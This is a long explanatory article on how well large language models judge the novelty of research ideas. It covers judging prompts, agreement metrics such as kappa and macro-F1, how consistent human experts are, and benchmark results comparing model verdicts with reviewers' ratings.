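# How reliable are language models as judges of research novelty?

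## What is a language model asked to do when it judges novelty?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, classify or compare pieces of work. Such judges grade chatbot answers, short stories and exam scripts, and researchers now also use them to decide whether a research idea is new. Novelty here means how much a contribution differs in substance from what people already knew at a given date. The ideas range from paragraph-long proposals to abstracts of finished papers. Many are generated ideas, meaning ideas written by another language model.

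Language models are attractive as judges of novelty mostly because they save experts' time. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs of ideas for novelty, which took about five hours. Automated research systems generate ideas much faster than that. One pipeline surveyed in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 4,000 ideas and still has roughly 200 after deleting near-duplicates. At the professor's rate of ten minutes a pair, comparing each of those 200 ideas with just one other would take about two working days.

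### One judgement from input to verdict

A good example is the reference prompt that Sternlicht and colleagues published in full. They begin by instructing the model to act as a senior reviewer for an AI conference such as ICLR, a leading machine-learning venue, and to consider only novelty, not whether the idea is clear or feasible. An instruction that gives the model an expert's identity is called an expert persona, and whether it improves the verdict has to be tested.

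The idea itself comes next, as an abstract. If the idea comes from a human paper, Sternlicht and colleagues first have another model remove benchmark scores and claims to beat particular rivals, because an idea that nobody has carried out yet cannot have results. The rest of the wording stays, including any claim to be the first to do something. Such claims could affect the model's judgement. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, compared 99,245 journal articles and found that abstracts with stock phrases claiming novelty received higher quality scores from ChatGPT. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the gap was wider for originality than for significance or rigour. Papers that claim novelty may be more novel on average, so the phrases need not have caused the higher scores.

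The prompt then defines an idea as novel if it introduces concepts, methods, evaluations or resources that did not exist before, combines existing ones in a non-trivial way, or applies them to an unexplored problem area. A combination of common methods does not count unless it is very unlike existing work. The model must judge the idea by what the abstract contains, not by what it could become if someone formulated it better. The model also must not assume that a new algorithm ranks above a new dataset or a new analysis.

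Finally, the model writes out its reasoning, followed by a single digit in a fixed format that a program can read, 1 for novel and 0 for not novel. For one idea from the less novel half of the benchmark, the model described a broad combination of known components and answered 0. Since the same model can give different answers to the same input, Sternlicht and colleagues run the prompt three times and take the majority answer. The reference set-up includes no literature search, so the model can draw only on the prior work it retains from training.

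Someone else might reasonably have set up any part of this task differently, and some rewordings of the prompt change a judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

### Why novelty is harder to judge than grammar

Judging a paper's novelty requires knowledge of prior work, unlike finding a grammatical error or checking a proof line by line. The same text can be new compared with one body of work and stale compared with another. Liu and Zhai (2026) base their tests in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* on this point. A paper's novelty score should fall when someone adds a copy of the paper to the pool of prior work, and rise when the pool comes from an earlier period.

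Dates cause particular trouble for language models because their training data end at a cutoff. A model with an old cutoff and no search tool may judge an idea to be new when it was published after the cutoff. If the cutoff is recent, the training data may already include the paper being assessed. Sternlicht and colleagues guard against this second problem by using only models whose training data end before the submission deadline of the papers they test.

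Calling an idea novel also means claiming that no earlier paper contains it. No search can prove this, though finding one such paper would disprove it. Developers who give a judge a search tool therefore have to decide how to treat a fruitless search, and they have made different choices. The AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to finished paper, searches for at most ten rounds and counts an idea as not novel if there is no verdict by then. CoI-Agent, which generates ideas, passes an idea if the search returns nothing. Liu and colleagues found both rules in the released software.

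Novelty covers several things, and an idea can have some without the others. If nobody has ever run a standard image classifier on photographs of Estonian manhole covers, the experiment would be original, but any reader could have proposed it. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria give an idea separate scores from 0 to 3 for how far its framing goes beyond the background literature, whether it addresses a gap there, and how non-obvious it is. The manhole cover experiment would do well on the first but get 0 for non-obviousness, the score for a standard next experiment.

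Most judges nevertheless return a single number. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a five-point scale on which 1 means that every aspect exists in prior work, 2 means a minor variation, 3 means a new combination or application of known approaches, and 4 means the introduction of new aspects. A 5 also requires the potential to open up new directions, so the top score depends partly on the size of the advance. The specimen prompt reduces the judgment further, to a yes or no. Sternlicht and colleagues use the standard of a top AI conference, which an idea can fail to meet even if it is original in some respect.

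A proposal can also be new in one part and old in another. Liu and colleagues had a model break proposals into their separate contributions, and it found an average of about 2.5 per proposal. They argue that each claim should be judged separately, since most papers, including very original ones, build on established work.

Human reviewers also mix novelty with other qualities. In 2022 and 2023, the ICLR review form asked for a single rating of "technical novelty and significance". Liu and Zhai took the 100 papers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, choosing only papers on which reviewers agreed. A paper's group alone correctly predicted whether the conference had accepted it in 93.5% of cases. A language model that matches such ratings may have detected novelty, or only general quality.

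### One idea, two ideas or a tournament

The specimen prompt uses pointwise judging, in which the judge sees one idea and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two ideas and says which is more novel. Sternlicht and colleagues also have a pairwise version of their prompt, with the same role, definition and warnings, in which the final digit indicates the idea judged more novel.

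Pairwise judging removes the need to decide how novel an idea must be to count as novel, but models tend to favour an idea because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Sternlicht and colleagues make three calls with one idea first and three with the other first. The idea that wins more of the six calls wins the comparison, and an even split is a tie.

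Tournament ranking orders many ideas by comparing them in pairs. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of ideas, so 200 ideas make 19,900 pairs, or 119,400 calls at six calls per pair. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) discusses schemes that need fewer comparisons, including a sorting procedure in which the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of ideas. A knockout needs even fewer if the goal is only to find a winner, with 199 matches for 200 ideas. Robin, a system that proposes hypotheses for laboratory testing, instead uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert wins and losses into a strength for each candidate. In this model, a candidate with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Novelty is one of five criteria in Robin's comparisons.

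A tournament cannot establish that the winning idea is new, because it only ranks ideas against each other. One has to come first even if all 200 are already in textbooks.

### Where the verdicts go

Language models most often judge novelty inside automated research systems, where they decide which ideas receive further computing time and human attention. Liu and colleagues surveyed 17 such systems and found that they vary widely in how they use these judgments. The AI Scientist discards any idea that fails its novelty check. CoI-Agent sends the overlapping paper to its idea generator, which tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. ResearchAgent rates originality from 1 to 5 to guide revision and never rejects an idea. AI-Researcher has a model pick the most novel of five ideas with the search tools switched off, and drops the other four.

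Researchers also use LLM judges to compare whole systems. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each of its candidate hypotheses against databases of papers and filters out those that overlap with earlier work. To show that the system is better than four rivals, Xu, Zhu and colleagues then have an LLM judge rate the originality of each system's ideas, along with other qualities. A published claim that one system has more novel ideas than another can thus rest largely on a model's ratings. If the filter and the final judge happened to share a bias, the system's ideas would score higher without being more original.

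Language models also judge novelty as part of peer review. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment so far. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and the stage that assessed a paper's significance could search the web for related literature. Authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, but in their written comments the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. In a test with deliberately planted flaws, the finished reviews caught 64% of all the flaws but only 45% of those concerning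 significance, the category closest to novelty.

King and Worthington report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Their finding concerns reviews as a whole, and a review can be excellent on methods but wrong about what is new. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) focus on novelty, with a pipeline meant to help human reviewers assess it.

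Some reviewers use language models even when the rules forbid it. In 2026 ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran an experiment in which one group of reviewers had to work without any language model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the respondents under that rule admitted in a later survey to having used one. It is not known how many of them asked it about novelty.

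### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are experts' verdicts on the same ideas. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of ideas on which the judge and the experts give the same answer. This measure can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

In an invented example, experts have labelled 200 ideas, 180 as novel and 20 as not novel. Judge A calls nearly all of them novel. Judge B is more discriminating but makes the same number of mistakes.

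| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas it calls novel | 194 | 168 |
| Novel ideas it gets right (of 180) | 175 | 162 |
| Not-novel ideas it gets right (of 20) | 1 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87.6% | 77.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The chance row holds the agreement one would expect if the judge handed out its verdicts at random, in the same proportions. Judge A says "novel" 97% of the time and the experts 90% of the time, so the two would coincide on "novel" in 0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3% of cases and on "not novel" in 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3%. Together that makes 87.6%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the judge actually achieves:

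κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A's kappa is (0.88 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Judge A is close to useless as a filter, since it lets through 19 of the 20 stale ideas.

High raw agreement means more when the labels are evenly split. Sternlicht and colleagues used a model to pick out passages in which reviewers praise or dispute a paper's novelty. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 94%. Because the sample held about as many positive passages as negative ones, chance alone would produce agreement on only about half, and kappa is 0.89. Kappa shifts with the mix of labels, so values from different datasets are not strictly comparable.

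Macro-F1 handles the same problem differently. F1 combines precision and recall for each class, and it is low if either is low. For the not-novel class, precision is the share of the judge's "not novel" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of not-novel ideas that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so the 20 not-novel ideas together count as much as the 180 novel ones. Judge A's F1 is 0.94 on the novel class and 0.08 on the not-novel class.

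The opposite failure occurs in working systems. Liu and colleagues disguised published papers as 380 new proposals and ran them through several novelty checks. The check from one well-known pipeline rejected all 380, but it also rejected 359 of them after the researchers removed the original papers from the pool, so the first result is weak evidence that it can detect copied work.

Accuracy is easier to interpret in pairwise judging, because random guessing gets half the pairs right, but ties need a scoring rule. Sternlicht and colleagues report accuracy both with half credit for ties and with no credit.

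The usual measure for scores on a scale is correlation, often Spearman's, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. It shows how well the judge ranks more novel ideas above less novel ones, but not whether its scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scores every idea two points higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same score. The mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the judge's scores and the experts', does reflect this difference. Schopf and Färber report it alongside macro-F1 because macro-F1 treats the five scores as separate categories, so a 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1 when the experts gave a 5.

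A model's ratings can correlate well with reviewers' novelty ratings without measuring novelty. Liu and Zhai tested a system called RAG-Novelty, which gives a model a summary of related work and has it rate a paper. In their sample of ICLR papers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty ratings. When Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one from another paper chosen at random, the correlation was 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation nearly disappeared. These results suggest that the model was mostly rating how good the title and abstract looked.

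## How far do human experts agree about novelty?

Experts often disagree about how novel an idea is, which limits what a comparison with them can show about a language model. If a model's verdicts match a reviewer's poorly, the model may be bad at the task, or few other experts would share the reviewer's verdicts. Telling these apart requires knowing how well experts agree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts.

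### The founding study

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first controlled comparison of experts' research ideas with a language model's. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as factuality, coding and social bias.

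A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one idea on the same topic for every human idea. It read related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, deleted near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Si picked a third group of 49 ideas by hand from the machine-written ideas. Only 17 of these were also among the system's top choices.

Si and his co-authors tried to hide where the ideas came from by using the same template for every proposal and having a language model rewrite them all in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the machine-written ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The reviewers scored ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty and four other qualities, spending about half an hour on each idea. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel.

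The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, while the machine-written ideas averaged 5.64 when the system chose them and 5.81 when Si did. Both machine-written groups scored significantly higher than the human one, whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as the unit of analysis. The system's choices were rated slightly less feasible than the human ideas, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

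The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary ideas from experts with a selection from thousands of machine-written ones.

### Agreement between reviewers

Group averages can differ reliably even when reviewers disagree about individual ideas. Each average above comes from more than 100 reviews, so much of the individual variation cancels out.

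To measure agreement on individual ideas, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for full papers at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues suggest that ideas are harder to agree on because reviewers cannot see experimental results.

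They also tested several LLM judges on the ideas with the highest and lowest average scores. The best, a pairwise judge using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 53.3% consistent with the human reviewers. GPT-4o was 50.0% consistent when it scored ideas directly and 45.0% when it compared them in pairs. The AI Scientist's LLM reviewer was 43.3% consistent.

Si and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably. The gap between the best model judge (53.3%) and the human reviewers (56.1%) is weak evidence for that. The top and bottom quarters together hold only about 70 ideas, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly six points, which is too large to distinguish the model from the reviewers, or either from guessing. The tasks differed too, because the reviewers had to match half of an idea's reviews, often just one, whereas the models had to match the average of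 all of them, which is a steadier target. Si and colleagues also describe the figures as agreement on "review scores", without saying that these were novelty scores.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more precise figure from a much larger dataset in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from OpenReview, a website that hosts peer reviews. They took pairs of papers from the same conference to which one reviewer slot, such as "reviewer 1", had given different scores, and checked whether another slot, such as "reviewer 3", put the two papers in the same order. Excluding ties, it did so in 61.0% of cases.

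The reviewer in a given slot usually changes from paper to paper. If the better paper gets a harsh reviewer 1 and the worse paper a lenient one, the papers' order can flip even if everyone agrees about their merits. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61.0% as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed, and the LLM judges they tested fell short of it. Like the conference figures from Si and colleagues, the 61.0% figure comes from general review scores, so it is only a rough guide to agreement on novelty.

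Some disagreement about novelty is legitimate because experts know different things. Bao and colleagues also asked scientists to rate machine-written hypotheses based on the scientists' recent papers. The more a hypothesis resembled a scientist's own, the less novel and more probable that scientist found it. Two careful experts can therefore give the same idea different novelty scores if one has already had a similar thought.

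### The same ideas after the experiments

A novelty rating would be more useful if it predicted what experts think of the finished research. In a follow-up to the first study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from that study to 43 researchers, who carried them out and wrote short papers on the results. Machines wrote 24 of the ideas and people wrote 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing which ideas were machine-written.

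| | Novelty of the idea alone | Novelty after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Machine-written ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |

The machine-written ideas lost about a point, significantly more than the human ideas, which lost almost nothing. Afterwards the two groups no longer differed significantly in novelty. Both averages were just below 5. On the review form, a 5 means that an idea has some differences from existing work but not enough to justify a new paper.

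The form also asked whether an idea "brings fresh insights", so disappointing results could reasonably lower its novelty score, even though they should not affect whether anyone has proposed the idea before. Novelty ratings moved with reviewers' opinions of the whole project, with a correlation of 0.81 between changes in a project's novelty and overall scores. Writing out the method in full may have revealed similarities to earlier work that were not apparent from the proposal. The passage of time is a less likely explanation, because newly published papers should have made the human ideas look less novel too.

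The novelty scores of individual ideas in the first study, before execution, were almost uncorrelated with their scores in the second, after execution (−0.02 for machine-written ideas and −0.08 for human ones). With so few projects, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.4. Even so, a judge that perfectly reproduced the first set of scores would have been little help in predicting the second.

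### The same scientist, asked twice

Experts disagree partly because each expert's own judgments are inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists at Duke University rate seven ideas each in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas were machine-written. The seventh came from a recent paper in the scientist's field and was the same in both rounds, though nobody told the scientists that an idea would be repeated.

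The consistency between the two ratings of the repeated idea was 0.59 for overall quality and 0.60 for originality, where 1 means perfect consistency. A scientist's overall score has to change by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before one can be confident that the scientist's opinion has really changed. These figures may overstate how consistently scientists judge the ideas themselves. Each scientist had a different repeated idea, so scientists who are always generous or always strict also raise the measured consistency, even though those habits don't show which idea is better.

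The evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for drift, the gradual shift in standards that the paper's title refers to. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points in the second round (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so there may have been no general shift. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the number of days between rounds did not explain the changes.

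Even a small shift in human ratings can matter when developers use them to tune a system. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an LLM judge to match the scientists' scores and used it to select the machine-written ideas for the second. The scientists rated these ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but their ratings of the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. After correction for each scientist's own shift, the difference between the new and earlier ideas was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The study was too small to rule out a modest real gain, but without the repeated idea the researchers could easily have mistaken the shift in ratings for an improvement.

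### The ceiling that noisy labels impose

Inconsistent human labels limit how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of the idea's underlying novelty, defined as the average rating that very many experts would give it, and random error that differs from expert to expert. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from underlying novelty. It is also the expected correlation between two experts who rate the same ideas independently.

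A judge cannot predict random error. Its correlation with one expert's ratings is therefore

correlation with the expert = correlation with underlying novelty × √reliability

For a perfect judge, the first term on the right is 1, so the judge's correlation with the expert equals the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.36, that correlation is only 0.60.

Averaging several experts cancels some of the error. For *k* experts, each with reliability *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average as

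*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

For four experts this is 1.44 / 2.08, or 0.69, and its square root is 0.83. The same judge scores 0.83 instead of 0.60 because the labels are better.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation | Highest agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 86% |

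The last column shows how often a perfect judge would put two ideas in the same order as the experts' average. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so that a correlation of *r* corresponds to agreement on a share 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. On that assumption, the 61.0% agreement that Bao and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers, so a reliability of 0.36 is realistic for conference scores. A perfect judge would agree with a single reviewer on only about 70% of pairs, compared with about 61% for a second reviewer and 50% for guessing.

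The reliability of novelty ratings may be lower still. It can be roughly estimated from the scores in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, where each idea had two or three reviews. Averaging an idea's reviews shrinks the spread of scores more when the reviews are mostly noise. For the human ideas, the standard deviation was 1.79 across single reviews and 1.26 across the ideas' averages. If the reviews were pure noise, the second figure would have been about 1.15. Over all three groups of ideas, the estimated reliability is about 0.15, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with one reviewer's at just under 0.4 at most. The estimate is very uncertain because each group had only 49 ideas, but it is consistent with the low agreement of 56.1%.

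A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still be an imperfect judge of novelty. At a reliability of 0.36, two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.36, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with one expert is 0.60. A model whose correlation with each expert is 0.45 exceeds the agreement between experts, but its correlation with underlying novelty is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

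Averaging expert judgments also does not remove mistakes that the experts share. If most reviewers mistake unfamiliar vocabulary for originality, adding more reviewers will not remove that mistake from their average, and a language model that makes the same mistake will look accurate. Si and colleagues warn that even a model that matches human agreement may merely be more consistent than people while relying on misleading features of the text.

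### Does a better review mean a better verdict?

King and Worthington found that AI reviews now beat those of paid experts, which seems to make AI a candidate to replace noisy human verdicts. They compared 134 human reviews with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same 124 manuscripts. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics to comment on papers before authors send them to a journal.

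Another language model, GPT-5.5, made most of the comparisons. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 pairs, and in the other two its choice depended on which review came first. Three former journal editors, who had not read the manuscripts, also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

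A bias towards machine-written prose does not easily explain the result. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. EconoTimes reports that an audit also found the AI reviews more accurate, with errors in 5% of their assessments of claims (57 of 1,039), against 16% in the human reviews (152 of 956). If well-paid experts make that many mistakes about a manuscript in front of them, they probably make mistakes about its novelty too.

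Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, that nobody checked them against human-written criteria, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, instead says the criteria were seven of rapidPeer's own review areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources.

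None of the seven areas is a verdict on novelty, though reviewers could comment on novelty under several of them. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular standard. Turner calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can do this job, and adds that the experiment did not test the different job of deciding what a journal should publish.

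A review can be very useful and still be wrong about novelty. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious statistical error, suggests a better graph and praises the paper as the first to link school closures to voter turnout, when someone published that result four years earlier. An author might well prefer this review to a vaguer one that names the earlier paper. Editors who have not read the manuscript would be unlikely to notice the mistake. The audit could also miss it, because a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and a manuscript that doesn't mention the earlier paper would contain none.

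Earlier studies suggest that AI reviews are particularly weak on novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shin and colleagues that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. Claude Opus 4.8 may no longer have this weakness, but testing that would require papers whose novelty has been established independently of the reviews.

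## How closely do models' verdicts match those of experts?

The largest tests of LLM judges found that they agree only weakly with experts about novelty. Several smaller tests, mostly of newer models, found much better agreement, in one case better than the experts' agreement with each other. The tests used different ideas and raters as well as different models, and some of the most striking figures are due more to the scoring rule than to the judge.

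### Scores of 3 and 4

RINoBench, Schopf and Färber's benchmark, contains 1,381 ideas rated on their five-point scale. They started with 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. About three reviewers had rated each paper for technical novelty and for empirical novelty. Schopf and Färber kept the 3,535 papers whose ratings differed by at most one point, averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into five levels. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach, and further quality checks removed more than half of the papers.

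Seven models scored 277 of the ideas. Two were 2024 versions of Meta's Llama. The other five were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, all released in 2025. With each idea, the models received the definitions of the five levels and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas at level 1, and only two of the Llama models correctly identified any at level 5. The table compares three of the models with simple rules that do not depend on the idea. The figures for the rules follow from the number of test ideas at each level.

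| Source of the scores | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 0.162 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.095 | 1.04 |
| Always 3 | 0.096 | 0.86 |
| Always 4 | 0.091 | 1.03 |
| Coin toss between 3 and 4 | 0.151 | 0.95 |
| Random choice from all five levels | 0.185 | 1.44 |

By these measures, even GPT-5 did little better than a coin toss between 3 and 4. Choosing at random from all five levels gives a higher macro-F1 than GPT-5's, because it correctly rates a few of the ideas at levels 1 and 5. Always answering 3 gives a smaller average error than the models' error of about one point, which Schopf and Färber describe as relatively low.

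Neither measure shows how well the models rank ideas. A judge that gave a 3 to the less novel half of the ideas and a 4 to the more novel half would be useful for ranking, but it would never match an expert score of 1, 2 or 5.

The labels also put the models at a disadvantage. Half of each label comes from ratings of empirical novelty, which depend partly on a paper's experiments, but the condensed ideas contain no results. In addition, the reviewers used ICLR's own form, and Schopf and Färber defined the five levels afterwards. A 1 on their scale means that every aspect of the idea exists in prior work, which is probably not literally true of most papers that reviewers rate poorly. It would therefore be reasonable for a model that follows the definition literally to avoid a 1.

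### Reasons that resemble a reviewer's

The models' explanations matched the reviewers' much more closely than the models' scores did. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what already existed and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its points lacked support in the idea or the related papers. A judge can evidently make most of the same points as the reviewers and still give a different score. For example, two people might agree that a paper's only new element is an unusual combination of known methods, but disagree about whether that deserves a 2 or a 4.

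The coverage figures make the models look somewhat better than they are. For every ten points that reviewers made about existing work, GPT-5 added about twelve more of its own, and a longer list is more likely to include any given point. Another language model, GPT-4.1, decided which points matched. Schopf and Färber also excluded ideas if the reviewers' reasons drew on anything outside the idea and the related papers, so the models could find every remaining point in those texts.

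A harder test of written assessments gave much lower figures. In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, and the reviewers' comments on each paper's novelty. They gave 19 models the sentences from each paper's introduction that describe its contribution, and asked for positive, neutral and negative comments on its novelty. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 23% of the reviewers' points, and GPT-5 matched 16%. The highest figure under any prompt was 27%, from SEA-E, a model specially trained on peer reviews.

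These models had less information than those in RINoBench. They saw only the authors' account of what was new, whereas the reviewers had read the whole paper and knew the field. The matching was also stricter. A program counted a reviewer's point as covered only if some sentence in the model's assessment scored as similar enough, so it could miss the same objection in different words.

Two of NovBench's other measures are easy to misread. "Correctness" compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. If the reviewers made three favourable comments and one criticism, a model gets full marks for making any three favourable comments and any one criticism, even if the reviewers would have rejected all four. "Relevance" measures how closely an assessment follows the paper's introduction, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human reviewers scored 2.79, lower than every general-purpose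 model with a plain prompt. Wu and colleagues explain that reviewers draw on their own knowledge rather than restate the paper, so a high score may only mean that the model paraphrased well.

The models' assessments also differed from the reviewers' in tone. GPT-4o made about as many positive comments as the reviewers did, but fewer negative ones and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model trained on reviews, was much more negative than the reviewers. Most of the reviews available to Wu and colleagues concern accepted papers, so the benchmark provides little evidence of whether a model would recognise a paper with nothing new in it.

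### Scientists judging hypotheses based on their own papers

Bao and colleagues ran by far the largest test with newly collected human ratings. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a language model extract each paper's research question and the relevant background. One question was why borrowers who are liable for each other's loans repay more reliably than individual borrowers. The researchers discarded any extract that revealed the paper's hypothesis. Twenty-six language models then proposed answers, and each paper's author received five of these answers, chosen to be as different as possible.

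Scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings. The 6% response rate is low, but respondents were similar to non-respondents in seniority, productivity, citations and previous use of AI.

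Three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers) rated the same hypotheses on the same scale. Their ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability never had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, with or without an expert persona. As in RINoBench, the scores bunched together, here slightly above the middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the models to use extreme scores, the standard deviation grew by only 0.33 points.

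Another test used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis as better than the other. The judges picked the better hypothesis either by scoring each one separately and taking the higher score, or by seeing both together and choosing. The two methods gave very different results for novelty.

| Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
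| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

The figures for separate scores are worse than guessing, probably because of ties. A pair counts as correct only if the judge's scores put the two hypotheses in the same order as the scientist's, so a tie counts as wrong. A judge that tied half of the pairs and ordered 60% of the rest correctly would get 30% overall. The 43% for Deep Research therefore shows that its separate scores were too coarse to choose between two hypotheses, not that it preferred the less novel one.

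In direct comparisons, Deep Research matched the 61.0% agreement between conference reviewers, though that figure is only a rough guide to how often reviewers agree on novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that existing judges fall below this level, which is true of the separate scores but not of Deep Research's direct comparisons. They also found that the verdicts in direct comparisons were unstable when they reworded the question without changing its meaning.

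A correlation of 0.35 may also understate how closely a judge's verdicts track novelty, because only one scientist rated each hypothesis. If these ratings are about as reliable as conference scores (0.36), a correlation of 0.35 with a single scientist's ratings corresponds to 0.58 with underlying novelty. But noise in the ratings probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation, since a model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings predicted their preferences better than any of the three judges did.

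The survey also defined novelty unusually, as how far a hypothesis introduced elements beyond the background and question supplied. An idea could therefore score well even if someone had already published it. A judge that searched the web and marked such an idea down would lose accuracy for applying the usual meaning of novelty.

### Smaller tests with better results

The favourable results come mostly from teams that needed a judge for their own experiments and checked its verdicts against people's first. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for research directions that fit the existing literature but that few researchers are likely to propose. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computing or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of research reports, so five people judged each pair. GPT-5.5 compared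 the same ten pairs.

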